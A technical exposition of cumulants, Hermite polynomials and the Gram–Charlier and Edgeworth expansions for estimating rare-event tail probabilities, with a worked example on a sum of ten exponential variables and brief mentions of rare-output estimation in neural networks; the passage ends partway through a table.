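# Estimating tail and rare-event probabilities from a few cumulants

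## Tail probabilities, cumulants and the test case

A tail probability is the probability that a random quantity exceeds a threshold far from its mean. Examples are the probability that a year's insurance claims exceed the insurer's reserves, or that background noise in a particle detector produces a peak as high as a real signal would. The tail probability can be calculated by integrating the quantity's full distribution, but often people know only the mean, the variance, and perhaps two or three more numbers that describe how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are. The most convenient form of these numbers is the distribution's cumulants. The problem is to estimate the tail probability from a few cumulants and a threshold.

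Statisticians have several methods for estimating tail probabilities from a few cumulants. The Gram–Charlier and Edgeworth expansions multiply the normal (bell-shaped) curve by a correcting polynomial. The Cornish–Fisher expansion instead starts from a given probability and estimates the corresponding threshold. Saddlepoint approximations reweight the distribution so that its mean is at the threshold, then approximate the reweighted distribution. For a distribution close to normal, all of these methods do well near the mean, but their results can differ by orders of magnitude in the tails.

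The obvious alternative is to draw samples and count. If the event has a small probability p, the fraction of N independent samples in which it occurs has a standard error of about √(p/N), or a relative error of 1/√(pN). A relative error of ten per cent therefore requires about 100/p samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that once p falls below 1/N, the standard error is larger than p itself and sampling does worse than guessing zero. The count is then almost always 0, which does not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The difference matters when the number of trials is enormous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of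 language models, which can be used so widely that low-probability outputs eventually become certain to occur. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is motivated by the worry of catastrophic behaviour so rare that billions of samples might not contain one case.

### From moments to cumulants

The k-th moment of a random quantity X is mₖ = E[Xᵏ], the average of its k-th power. The k-th central moment, μₖ = E[(X − m₁)ᵏ], is the same average taken around the mean. The moment generating function (MGF) packs all the moments into one function of a variable t:

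M(t) = E[exp(tX)] = 1 + m₁t + m₂t²/2! + m₃t³/3! + …

The k-th derivative of M at t = 0 is the k-th moment if M is finite on some interval around 0. Under this condition, every moment is finite and the power series of M converges near 0, a theorem set out in lecture notes from Simon Fraser University.

The cumulant generating function (CGF) is the logarithm of the MGF, K(t) = ln M(t), and the k-th cumulant κₖ is the k-th derivative of K at 0. So

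K(t) = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + κ₄t⁴/4! + …

To get the cumulants from the moments, put the series for M into ln(1 + u) = u − u²/2 + u³/3 − … and collect powers of t. The coefficient of t is m₁. The coefficient of t² is m₂/2 − m₁²/2, which makes κ₂ = m₂ − m₁², the variance. Two more rounds of the same bookkeeping give the list in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Semi-invariant* (an older name for a cumulant):

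- κ₁ = m₁
- κ₂ = m₂ − m₁²
- κ₃ = m₃ − 3m₁m₂ + 2m₁³
- κ₄ = m₄ − 3m₂² − 4m₁m₃ + 12m₁²m₂ − 6m₁⁴

The formulas are shorter in central moments: κ₂ = μ₂, κ₃ = μ₃ and κ₄ = μ₄ − 3μ₂². A normal distribution with variance μ₂ has a fourth central moment of 3μ₂², so κ₄ is the difference between μ₄ and its normal value. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2. All its cumulants from the third on are therefore zero, so a distribution with a non-zero κ₃ or κ₄ is not normal.

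The size of κ₃ and κ₄ depends on the units of X, so people usually divide them by powers of the standard deviation. The standardised third cumulant, κ₃/κ₂^(3/2), is the skewness, which is positive when the right tail is longer. The standardised fourth cumulant, κ₄/κ₂², is the excess kurtosis, which is, loosely speaking, positive when the tails are heavier than a normal distribution's.

Some distributions have cumulants even though their MGF is infinite for every t other than 0. MathWorld's *Cumulant* starts from the characteristic function E[exp(itX)], where i is the imaginary unit, because this function is always finite. The cumulants up to order n then exist whenever the absolute moments up to order n are finite. For example, Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom has nine finite cumulants but no usable MGF.

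### Why sums are nearly normal, and how nearly

Cumulants are more convenient than moments because they add. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(t(X + Y)) is the product of the separate averages, so the MGFs multiply and their logarithms add. Hence κₖ(X + Y) = κₖ(X) + κₖ(Y) for every k. Central moments lose this property at the fourth order, where MathWorld gives

μ₄(X + Y) = μ₄(X) + 6μ₂(X)μ₂(Y) + μ₄(Y).

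The fourth cumulants of independent variables add, but their fourth central moments generally do not. An exponential variable with mean 1 has a fourth cumulant of 6 and a fourth central moment μ₄ of 9. The sum of two independent ones has a fourth cumulant of 12 and a μ₄ of 24.

Now add n independent copies of the same variable. Each cumulant of the sum is n times the original, including the variance. The standard deviation is therefore √n times the original, and the standardised k-th cumulant of the sum is

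nκₖ / (nκ₂)^(k/2) = n^(1−k/2) × κₖ/κ₂^(k/2).

For a sum of n independent, identically distributed terms, skewness shrinks like 1/√n, excess kurtosis like 1/n, and the fifth standardised cumulant like n^(−3/2). These rates describe the convergence in the central limit theorem, and they are why a few cumulants might be enough, since for large n each further cumulant matters less than the one before. Nica and Ortmann (2025), in *A Gaussian integral formula for the Hermite polynomials*, prove that if κₖ is the first non-zero cumulant beyond the variance, the leading correction to the normal density has size n^(−(k−2)/2), the same power of n as the standardised cumulant. In one of their examples, from neural networks, the contribution of a single neuron with random normal weights has no skewness and an excess kurtosis of 15, which is far from normal, but the sum over 20 such neurons has an excess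 kurtosis of only 0.75.

Many quantities that are not plain sums behave in the same way. *Improved Inference for the Signal Significance* (2016), which corrects the tail probabilities that physicists use to decide whether a signal is real, assumes that the kth cumulant of its test statistic is of order n^(−(k−2)/2) and calls this typical. This scaling describes what happens as n grows with k held fixed, so for a given n the standardised cumulants need not get smaller as k rises.

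### Measured and derived cumulants

The cumulants that one actually has, usually the first three or four, are the tracked cumulants. They can come from two quite different places.

Formulas called k-statistics estimate cumulants from samples. The estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, but their noise rises quickly with the order. For a normal quantity with variance 1, the standard error of the k-th estimated cumulant is about √(k!/N), where N is the number of samples. With a million samples, the standard error is about 0.0025 for the third cumulant and about 0.027 for the sixth. Heavy tails make these errors much larger, because a few extreme values then dominate the high powers. Even with better estimators, if no sample came near the threshold, the tail estimate depends on the samples' behaviour closer to the mean and on an assumption about how the curve continues.

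One can also derive the cumulants from how the quantity is generated. For a sum of independent variables with known distributions, each cumulant is exactly the sum of the variables' cumulants of the same order. For neural networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues use a method they call cumulant propagation, which computes approximate cumulants layer by layer from the weights, without running any input through the network. Derived cumulants have no sampling noise, though they may have approximation errors. They also reflect the whole distribution of inputs, including inputs too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

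### Hermite polynomials

The polynomials that correct a normal curve are nearly always Hermite polynomials. Chebyshev studied them in the middle of the nineteenth century in order to describe slightly non-normal distributions, a few years before Hermite did, according to Blinnikov and Moessner (1997), in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions*. The n-th one, Heₙ, has degree n and leading coefficient 1, and the whole family is orthogonal under the standard normal distribution: if Z is a standard normal variable, E[Heₘ(Z)Heₙ(Z)] is 0 when m and n differ and n! when they are equal. Starting from He₀ = 1 and He₁ = x, the recursion Heₙ₊₁(x) = x·Heₙ(x) − n·Heₙ₋₁(x) produces the rest:

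- He₂(x) = x² − 1
- He₃(x) = x³ − 3x
- He₄(x) = x⁴ − 6x² + 3
- He₅(x) = x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x

(Physicists use a differently scaled family, written Hₙ, and mixing up the two is an easy way to get a wrong answer.)

If a quantity X has mean 0 and variance 1, the averages of He₃(X), He₄(X) and He₅(X) equal its third, fourth and fifth cumulants. The third is the skewness, E[He₃(X)] = μ₃, the fourth is the excess kurtosis, E[He₄(X)] = μ₄ − 6 + 3 = μ₄ − 3, and the fifth is E[He₅(X)] = μ₅ − 10μ₃. The average of He₆(X) is the sixth cumulant plus an extra term, κ₆ + 10κ₃².

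Hermite polynomials are also easy to integrate over a tail. Write φ for the standard normal density. The derivative of Heₖ₋₁(x)φ(x) is −Heₖ(x)φ(x), so the integral of Heₖ(x)φ(x) from z to infinity is Heₖ₋₁(z)φ(z). A correction to the density therefore gives a correction to the tail probability without numerical integration. The drawback is that Heₖ(z) is roughly zᵏ far from the mean, so a small cumulant may be multiplied by a very large number. For example, He₅(z) is about 47 at z = 3.16 and about 7,700 at z = 6.32.

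### Ten exponentials

Those two values of z belong to a test case that is simple enough to solve exactly and lopsided enough to cause trouble. Let S be the sum of ten independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, and ask how often S exceeds 20 and how often it exceeds 30. (Twice S has the chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, one of the examples on which Blinnikov and Moessner try out their expansions.)

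A single exponential variable has density exp(−x) for x > 0, so its MGF is the integral of exp(tx − x), which is 1/(1 − t) for t below 1 and infinite from there on. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by ten gives

K(t) = −10 ln(1 − t) = 10(t + t²/2 + t³/3 + t⁴/4 + …),

and reading off the coefficient of tᵏ/k! gives κₖ = 10(k − 1)!. The first five cumulants are 10, 10, 20, 60 and 240. The mean and the variance are both 10, the skewness is 20/10^(3/2) = 0.632 and the excess kurtosis is 60/100 = 0.6. The next two standardised cumulants are 0.76 and 1.2, larger than the ones before them, because at n = 10 the factorial has already overtaken the powers of n.

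The exact tail probability comes from reading the ten variables as waiting times. Suppose events happen at random at an average rate of one per minute. The gaps between them are exponential with mean 1, and S is the time of the tenth event. S exceeds x precisely when at most nine events have happened by time x, and the number of events by time x has a Poisson distribution with mean x. Therefore

P(S > x) = exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x⁹/9!).

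DLMF's *Special Values*, a page of the US standards institute's online handbook of mathematical functions, gives the same identity as a special case of the incomplete gamma function. At x = 20, the bracket is 2,423,600 and exp(−20) is 2.061×10⁻⁹, so the probability is 4.995×10⁻³. At x = 30, the bracket is 76,106,410 and exp(−30) is 9.358×10⁻¹⁴, so the probability is 7.12×10⁻⁶.

The crudest estimate from cumulants treats S as normal and uses only its mean and variance. The estimate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the standardised threshold z, which is the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. For a threshold of 20, z = (20 − 10)/√10 = 3.16, and for 30, z = (30 − 10)/√10 = 6.32.

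| Threshold | z | Exact probability | Normal approximation | Absolute error | Exact ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.16 | 4.995×10⁻³ | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | −4.2×10⁻³ | 6.4 |
| 30 | 6.32 | 7.12×10⁻⁶ | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ | −7.1×10⁻⁶ | 56,000 |

Absolute error is the estimate minus the truth. It shrinks in the tail because the probabilities there are small. The normal approximation's absolute error is almost 600 times smaller at 30 than at 20, yet the approximation is far worse at 30, where it gives a probability of one in eight billion for an event that happens about once in 140,000 draws of S. Relative error, the absolute error divided by the truth, is the measure that matters for rare events, and here it goes from −84% at 20 to −99.998% at 30. An underestimate's relative error can't go below −100%, the value for an estimate of zero, so severe underestimates all score about the same. The ratio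 of truth to estimate still distinguishes them, so it has its own column. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* lists missed failure modes as a consequence of underestimates, and false alarms and misdirected auditing as consequences of overestimates.

The normal approximation fails in the upper tail because its density falls too fast. It falls like exp(−(x − 10)²/20), while the density of S falls like x⁹exp(−x), whose logarithm drops almost in a straight line. The gap between the two log densities grows without limit as the threshold moves out. The normal approximation is also wrong in the lower tail. Because it is symmetric about 10, it puts the same probability below 0 as above 20, 7.8×10⁻⁴, although a sum of waiting times cannot be negative. Both errors come from ignoring the skewness, which the next cumulant, κ₃, captures.

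## The Gram–Charlier series: correcting a normal curve with polynomials

The Gram–Charlier series keeps the normal curve and multiplies it by a polynomial that gives it the right skewness and kurtosis. It takes its name from J. P. Gram and C. V. L. Charlier, whose papers of 1883 and 1914 are the original references in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gram-Charlier series*. (Strictly, this is the "type A" series. Type B corrects a Poisson distribution instead.)

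### Deriving the series

Let X have mean 0, variance 1 and density p, and suppose that p is a normal density times a sum of Hermite polynomials:

p(x) = φ(x) × [a₀ + a₁He₁(x) + a₂He₂(x) + a₃He₃(x) + …].

To find the coefficient aₘ, multiply both sides by Heₘ(x) and integrate over all x. The left side becomes E[Heₘ(X)]. On the right, orthogonality removes every term except the m-th, which contributes aₘ × m!. Hence

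aₘ = E[Heₘ(X)] / m!.

Blinnikov and Moessner describe the Gram–Charlier series as a Fourier expansion of the ratio p/φ, with Hermite polynomials in place of sines and cosines.

The coefficient a₀ is 1, and a₁ and a₂ are 0 because X has mean 0 and variance 1. The next two are a₃ = κ₃/6 and a₄ = κ₄/24, where κ₃ and κ₄ are the standardised cumulants, that is, the skewness and the excess kurtosis. With four tracked cumulants the series stops there:

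p(x) ≈ φ(x) × [1 + κ₃He₃(x)/6 + κ₄He₄(x)/24].

Integrating this from z to infinity gives the tail probability and lowers the index of each Hermite polynomial by one. Writing Q(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z,

P(X > z) ≈ Q(z) + φ(z) × [κ₃He₂(z)/6 + κ₄He₃(z)/24].

Jondeau and Rockinger point out in *Estimating Gram-Charlier Expansions with Positivity Constraints* (1999) that the approximate density has exactly the right mean, variance, skewness and excess kurtosis. This is because x, x², x³ and x⁴ are all combinations of He₀ to He₄, and the omitted terms are orthogonal to these polynomials. Any error in the tail therefore comes from the higher cumulants.

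### The test case

The sum S of ten exponentials has a skewness of 0.632 and an excess kurtosis of 0.6. For the threshold 20, z² = 10, so He₂(z) = 9 and He₃(z) = 7z = 22.1. The bracket in the tail formula is 0.949 + 0.553 = 1.502. With φ(z) = 2.69×10⁻³ and Q(z) = 7.8×10⁻⁴, the estimate is 4.82×10⁻³. The exact value is 4.995×10⁻³, so the relative error is −3.5%, compared with −84% for the plain normal approximation.

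For the threshold 30, z² = 40, He₂(z) = 39 and He₃(z) = 234. The bracket is 4.11 + 5.85 = 9.96, φ(z) is 8.22×10⁻¹⁰, and the estimate is 8.3×10⁻⁹. This is about 65 times the normal approximation but still too low by a factor of about 860. The bracket would have to be roughly 8,700 to give the right answer. The ratio of the true density to the normal one grows faster than any polynomial, and the bracket is only a cubic in z.

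The obvious remedy is to use more cumulants. S has a formula for all of them, so one can continue the series as far as one likes:

| Cumulants used | Estimate above 20 | Estimate above 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 3.3×10⁻³ | 3.5×10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 4.8×10⁻³ | 8.3×10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 5.6×10⁻³ | 1.5×10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 6.5×10⁻³ | 6.1×10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 5.9×10⁻³ | 1.7×10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 4.5×10⁻³ | 3.7×10⁻⁷ |
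| 9 | 2.8×10⁻³ | 8.7×10⁻⁷ |
| Exact | 5.0×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

For the tail above 20, the estimate is too high with five cumulants and 44% too low with nine, so the good result with four was partly luck. For the tail above 30, the estimates rise towards the true value but are still too low by a factor of 8 with nine cumulants. Someone who did not know the true value could not tell from the first column of estimates how many cumulants to use.

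Part of the problem is the order of the terms. The sixth coefficient is (κ₆ + 10κ₃²)/720. In the test case its numerator is 5.2, and 4 of that comes from the skewness, which was already available at the third coefficient. The Edgeworth expansion groups terms by their power of the sample size, so it includes such contributions earlier.

### When the series converges

The series for S also fails to converge. Harald Cramér found a sufficient condition for convergence, which *Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem* (2016) restates. If p has bounded variation on every finite interval (roughly, it does not oscillate infinitely often) and the integral of p(x)exp(x²/4) over the real line is finite, then the series converges to p(x) wherever p is continuous. Loosely, the condition requires the density to fall faster than exp(−x²/4), the rate at which a normal density with variance 2 falls.

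Cramér illustrated the condition with the functions exp(−λx²), for which the series has a closed form. At x = 0 it is

(1/√(2λ)) × Σ [(2k)!/(k!² 4ᵏ)] × (1 − 1/(2λ))ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor in square brackets shrinks only like 1/√k, so whether the series converges depends on the power. For λ above 1/4, the base 1 − 1/(2λ) lies between −1 and 1 and the series converges. At λ = 1/4 the base is −1, and the series converges only because its terms alternate in sign. Below 1/4 the terms grow without limit. The series therefore diverges even for an exactly normal curve if its variance is more than twice that of the reference curve.

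An exponential tail decays far too slowly to meet the condition. If p falls like exp(−cx), then p(x)exp(x²/4) grows without limit for any c, because x²/4 eventually overtakes cx. The sum of ten thousand exponential variables is very nearly normal around its mean, but its tail is still eventually exponential, so its Gram–Charlier series also diverges.

This is visible in the coefficients. *Rényi Divergences in Central Limit Theorems* (2025) gives a theorem that the sum of E[Heₖ(X)]²/k! over all k is finite exactly when the integral of p²/φ is. For the standardised S, this integral is infinite. The terms of the sum fall from 0.067 at k = 3 to 0.005 at k = 5, which suggests convergence, but then climb to 0.115 at k = 9. The integral is finite if the density is continuous and falls at least as fast as exp(−ax²) for some a above 1/4. Asmussen, Goffard and Laub (2016) call this condition "close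 to necessary" in *Orthonormal polynomial expansions and lognormal sum densities*.

Blinnikov and Moessner demonstrate the divergence on a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of five standard normal variables. They plot its standardised density against Gram–Charlier approximations with 2, 6, 12 and 36 terms, and the approximations quickly get worse as the number of terms rises. Cosmologists have had the same problem with the distribution of density fluctuations in the early universe, whose tail matters for black hole formation. *Intrinsic non-Gaussianity of ultra slow-roll inflation* (2024) reports that the series does not converge for its distribution, and instead gets the tail from simulations of the fluctuations on a grid of 256³ points.

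Other expansions converge for a wider range of distributions. Blinnikov and Moessner get much better results on the same chi-squared distribution from the Gauss–Hermite series, which uses the physicists' Hermite polynomials. But its coefficients are averages of a polynomial times a normal density, which can't be computed from moments, so the series can't be used when only a few cumulants are known.

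Asmussen and colleagues also consider replacing the normal reference curve with a gamma density, which has an exponential tail, and replacing the Hermite polynomials with the Laguerre polynomials that are orthogonal under that density. If the gamma density falls like exp(−x/m), the density of interest only has to fall faster than exp(−x/(2m)). This would work perfectly in the test case, since S itself has a gamma distribution and the correction would be zero. It works because the reference curve already has the right tail, which can't be confirmed from the first four cumulants.

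Convergence concerns the limit of infinitely many terms at a fixed point, but a person with four cumulants has only the first few terms. Even if the series converges, the sum of those terms can have a huge relative error in the tail.

### Negative densities

Nothing in the derivation stops the polynomial from going below zero. In the test case at z = −3, He₃ is −18 and He₄ is 30, so the correction factor is

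1 − 1.897 + 0.75 = −0.147.

The approximate density is negative from about z = −4.4 to z = −2.8. Integrating it over all negative values of S gives a "probability" of −2.8×10⁻⁴ that a sum of waiting times is below zero. The normal approximation also gave this impossible event a nonzero probability, but a positive one. Adding the fifth and sixth cumulants does not help here either, since the factor at z = −3 drops to −0.95.

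Whether the four-cumulant density goes negative somewhere depends only on the skewness and the excess kurtosis. Barton and Dennis mapped the safe region numerically in 1952, and Draper and Tierney re-examined it in 1972. Jondeau and Rockinger trace the boundary with a geometric argument. For a fixed z, the pairs (κ₃, κ₄) that make the correction factor zero form a straight line. As z varies, the line moves, and the curve that all these lines touch contains the boundary. Setting both the factor and its derivative with respect to z to zero gives

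κ₃ = −24He₃(z)/d(z) and κ₄ = 72He₂(z)/d(z), where d(z) = z⁶ − 3z⁴ + 9z² + 9,

for z beyond √3 in either direction. The region is small. The excess kurtosis has to lie between 0 and 4, and the skewness can never exceed 1.05 in size, a limit it reaches when the excess kurtosis is about 2.45.

Spiring (2011), in *The Refined Positive Definite and Unimodal Regions for the Gram-Charlier and Edgeworth*, tabulates the boundary finely. At an excess kurtosis of 0.6 the largest safe skewness is 0.5525, so the test case, at 0.632, is outside. One can now also check a pair without a table. Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), in *A Separation Method for Quartic Positivity and the Valid Region of Gram-Charlier densities*, reduce the problem to a few inequalities that are simpler than an earlier exact solution by Kwon. With a = κ₃/6 and b = κ₄/24, the density is positive everywhere if 0 < b < 1/6 and

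3a² + 48b² < √48 × b × (3a² + 24b² + 4b)^(1/2),

a²(1 + 6b) + 16b²(1 + 2b) < (2/√27) × (3a² + 24b² + 4b)^(3/2).

The test case satisfies the first of these two inequalities but fails the second, where the left side is 0.0233 and the right side is 0.0220.

The Gram–Charlier density of a sum of many skewed terms still goes negative somewhere, even though the sum is closer to normal. When skewness and excess kurtosis are both small, Jondeau and Rockinger's formulas make the largest skewness that keeps the density nonnegative proportional to the excess kurtosis to the power 3/4. In a sum of n terms, the excess kurtosis shrinks like 1/n, so this limit shrinks like n^(−3/4), while the actual skewness shrinks only like n^(−1/2). The skewness therefore exceeds the limit for all large n. As n grows, though, the negative values move farther into the tail. With 10,000 exponentials, the density first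 turns negative near z = −7, where it is tiny anyway. This is harmless for most purposes, but not for estimating the tail probability at z = −7.

Longer series allow more combinations of cumulants. Lin and Zhang (2022), in *The valid regions of Gram–Charlier densities with high-order cumulants*, use semidefinite programming (a kind of numerical optimisation that can keep a polynomial positive) to compute the valid regions for series that stop at the sixth and eighth terms. Both regions are wider than the fourth-order one and include some negative values of the excess kurtosis. However, fixing one cumulant near its extreme value leaves very little room for the others.

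### Repairs, and what they do to the tail

Most of the work on avoiding negative densities comes from finance. If the density of a future price is negative over some interval, a contract that pays out only in that interval has a negative price, which creates an arbitrage opportunity. One fix is to restrict the coefficients to the region where the density is never negative. Jondeau and Rockinger do this by estimating two unrestricted numbers and mapping them smoothly into the region. They tested the method on franc–mark exchange rate options from 25 April 1997, a few days after the French president had called a snap election. The unrestricted fit gave a negative density. The restricted fit avoided this, but its skewness and kurtosis were noticeably different.

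In *Shrinkage and visualization of multivariate Gram-Charlier approximations*, Terdik and Taufer instead shrink the correction until the corrected density is non-negative over a chosen central interval. They scale either the whole correction by one number or the skewness and kurtosis terms separately.

Another approach is to square the polynomial, so the density can't be negative whatever the coefficients. León, Mencía and Sentana, in *Parametric properties of semi-nonparametric distributions, with applications to option valuation*, study densities of this type, which Gallant and Nychka introduced in 1987. With the same number of free parameters, these densities cover a much wider range of skewness and kurtosis than the restricted Gram–Charlier density. However, their coefficients are no longer the cumulants themselves, so you have to solve equations to match a given list of cumulants.

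On the test case, the first three repairs below move the coefficients just far enough to make the density non-negative everywhere. The last uses a single-peaked density made from a normal curve and a squared quadratic, with parameters chosen to match all four cumulants of S.

| Repair | Above 20 | Above 30 | Exact ÷ estimate at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8×10⁻³ | 8.3×10⁻⁹ | 860 |
| Lower the skewness to 0.5525 | 4.5×10⁻³ | 7.9×10⁻⁹ | 900 |
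| Raise the excess kurtosis to 0.746 | 5.2×10⁻³ | 9.5×10⁻⁹ | 750 |
| Scale the whole correction by 0.68 | 3.5×10⁻³ | 5.7×10⁻⁹ | 1,200 |
| Squared quadratic | 4.1×10⁻³ | 1.5×10⁻¹⁰ | 46,000 |

None of them makes the estimate at 30 accurate. Raising the kurtosis helps slightly, but only because it replaces a correct cumulant with a larger, incorrect one. Shrinking the correction moves the estimate back towards the normal approximation. The squared quadratic does worst, barely better than the normal curve, even though its four cumulants are right. To match them, it needs an underlying normal curve with a standard deviation only 0.81 times that of S, and the tail of this narrower curve falls even faster than that of the original normal curve.

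Evidence from real data supports the same conclusion. In *Multivariate Gram-Charlier Densities*, Perote and Del Brio fitted both unrepaired and always-positive versions to stock-market indices. They found that the two performed similarly and concluded that the choice between them depends on considerations other than accuracy.

Squaring the polynomial cannot fix the mismatch with an exponential tail. León and colleagues show that the MGF of a squared-polynomial density, before shifting and rescaling, is exp(t²/2) times a polynomial in t. It is therefore finite for every t, whereas the MGF of S is infinite for t ≥ 1. A normal curve times any polynomial, squared or not, has too thin a tail for S once the threshold is far enough out.

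## The Edgeworth expansion and its error in the tails

The Edgeworth expansion uses the same Hermite polynomials as the Gram–Charlier series but, for a sum of n independent variables, orders the terms by size, in powers of n^(−1/2), instead of by polynomial degree. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth developed it in 1907, according to *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021).

### Regrouping the terms

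Let X be a sum of n independent copies of one variable, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its cumulants κ₃, κ₄ and κ₅ then have sizes 1/√n, 1/n and n^(−3/2). The MGF of X is the exponential of its CGF:

M(t) = exp(t²/2) × exp(κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + κ₅t⁵/120 + …).

Expand the second factor with exp(u) = 1 + u + u²/2 + … and group the results by size:

1 + κ₃t³/6 + (κ₄t⁴/24 + κ₃²t⁶/72) + …

The κ₃² term is half the square of κ₃t³/6. Squaring something of size 1/√n gives something of size 1/n, so κ₃² belongs next to κ₄. (If the MGF is infinite, the same steps work with the characteristic function, which has it in place of t.)

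The integral of exp(tx)Heₖ(x)φ(x) over all x is tᵏexp(t²/2). To get back to a density, one therefore replaces each tᵏexp(t²/2) with Heₖ(x)φ(x). Integrating from z to infinity then lowers each index by one:

P(X > z) ≈ Q(z) + φ(z) × [κ₃He₂(z)/6 + κ₄He₃(z)/24 + κ₃²He₅(z)/72].

The last term is the only one missing from the four-cumulant Gram–Charlier formula, and it requires no further cumulants. The Gram–Charlier series includes it only in the sixth coefficient, so stopping that series at κ₄ omits a term of the same order as the κ₄ term. For a skewed variable, the error is then still of order 1/n, as it is with three cumulants.

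The next group, of size n^(−3/2), is φ(z) × [κ₅He₄(z)/120 + κ₃κ₄He₆(z)/144 + κ₃³He₈(z)/1296]. The r-th group has one product of cumulants for each way of writing r as a sum of positive integers, so there are three products for r = 3 and 22 for r = 8. Blinnikov and Moessner give a short algorithm that lists them, based on a formula that Petrov found in 1962.

### The theorem and Cramér's condition

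The classical theorem covers sums of n independent, identically distributed variables. It requires each variable to have s finite moments and meet Cramér's smoothness condition. If the expansion includes every group of terms down to size n^(−(s−2)/2), its absolute error shrinks faster than n^(−(s−2)/2), uniformly over all thresholds. With four cumulants (s = 4), the error shrinks faster than 1/n, the size of the last group kept. Bhattacharya and Ghosh proved a more general version for smooth functions of sample averages in 1978; Wei, Hu and Bai (2025) state it in *A general partial Cramér's condition for Edgeworth expansion*.

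Cramér's condition concerns the characteristic function f(t) = E[exp(itY)] of a single variable Y. It requires |f(t)| to stay below some number c < 1 as t goes to plus or minus infinity. This matters because recovering a probability from the characteristic function of a sum of n such variables involves an integral over all t. The cumulants describe f well only near t = 0, so the integrand has to be negligible elsewhere, and it is if |f(t)|ⁿ is at most cⁿ. An exponential variable with mean 1 satisfies the condition because |f(t)| = 1/√(1 + t²) tends to 0, but a variable that takes only whole-number values does not, because its characteristic function is periodic and keeps returning to 1.

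Variables whose values lie on an evenly spaced grid, or lattice, need a correction. The distribution function of their sum has jumps of size about 1/√n, so no smooth curve can approximate it to within order 1/n. The correction is to evaluate the formula halfway between two adjacent possible values. For example, the probability of at least 60 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is 0.0284. The normal approximation gives 0.0228 with a threshold of 60 but 0.0287 with 59.5. Fang and Liu (2022), in *Edgeworth Expansion by Stein's Method*, prove that the half-step reduces the error of the skewness-corrected formula to order 1/n for integer-valued variables whose possible values do not all lie on a coarser grid. With any other fraction of a step, the error is of order 1/√n.

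Some discrete variables, such as one that takes the values 0, 1 and √2, are not on a lattice but still fail Cramér's condition. *Universality of the mean number of real zeros of random trigonometric polynomials* (Angst and Poly, 2015) gives a weaker condition that nearly all of them meet. It lets |f(t)| approach 1 as long as it stays at least C/|t|ᵇ below 1, for some positive constants C and b. *A Uniform-in-P Edgeworth Expansion under Weak Cramér Conditions* (Song, 2019) uses this condition to derive an explicit rate for finite n and applies it to the bootstrap, which resamples observed data and so always works with a discrete distribution. Wei and colleagues weaken the condition differently, by requiring smoothness of only some of the quantities that enter a statistic. This covers the correlation between a continuous variable and a discrete one.

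Other recent proofs use Stein's method, which starts from the fact that E[Z·g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)] holds for all suitable functions g only if Z is standard normal, and measures how far a sum is from satisfying this equation. For variables with a continuous component, Fang and Liu use the method to recover the classical skewness correction with an error of order 1/n, without characteristic functions. *Edgeworth Expansions for Linear Rank Statistics Using Stein's Method* (2025) applies it to statistics computed from ranks, but still relies on an estimate of their characteristic function, which takes the place of Cramér's condition. All of these results, from Angst and Poly's onwards, broaden the class of sums for which the expansion is valid, but they still bound only the absolute error.

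### Asymptotic, not convergent

The theorem shows that the expansion is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the estimate as n grows with the number of groups fixed. It does not guarantee that the expansion is convergent, meaning that adding groups at a fixed n brings the estimate closer to the true value, and often the expansion is not. Blinnikov and Moessner show it diverging for a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, much as the Gram–Charlier series does.

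An asymptotic series can still be very accurate if one stops adding terms early enough. Blinnikov and Moessner use the size of the last group of terms as a rough measure of the error and stop when it becomes unacceptably large. They apply this to a cosmological model in which the velocity of matter is a sum of kicks from cosmic strings, hypothetical thin defects left over from the early universe. Increasing the number of strings per region from one to ten reduces the relative error of the probability density by about two orders of magnitude with four groups of terms and five orders with ten groups, as the theory predicts.

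### The test case

For the sum S of ten exponentials, the four-cumulant formula has these terms:

| Term | Size in n | Above 20 (z = 3.16) | Above 30 (z = 6.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(z) | 1 | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻¹⁰ |
| φ(z)κ₃He₂(z)/6 | n^(−1/2) | 2.55×10⁻³ | 3.4×10⁻⁹ |
| φ(z)κ₄He₃(z)/24 | 1/n | 1.49×10⁻³ | 4.8×10⁻⁹ |
| φ(z)κ₃²He₅(z)/72 | 1/n | 7.1×10⁻⁴ | 3.5×10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | 5.5×10⁻³ | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
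| Exact | | 5.0×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

The Edgeworth estimate of the probability of exceeding 20 is 11% too high. Gram–Charlier's error was smaller, at −3.5%, but that was partly luck. Above 30, the Edgeworth estimate is too low by a factor of about 160, compared with 860 for Gram–Charlier, but its last term makes up 81% of the total. That term was supposed to be the smallest correction and is by far the largest, so there is no reason to think the next one is negligible.

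The size of the last group is no longer a useful measure of the error either. Above 20, the 1/n group is 2.2×10⁻³ and the actual error is 5×10⁻⁴, so the group overestimates the error. Above 30, however, the group is 4.0×10⁻⁸ and the actual error is 7.1×10⁻⁶, almost 180 times larger.

More cumulants give the following estimates:

| Cumulants used | Group added, above 20 | Estimate above 20 | Group added, above 30 | Estimate above 30 |
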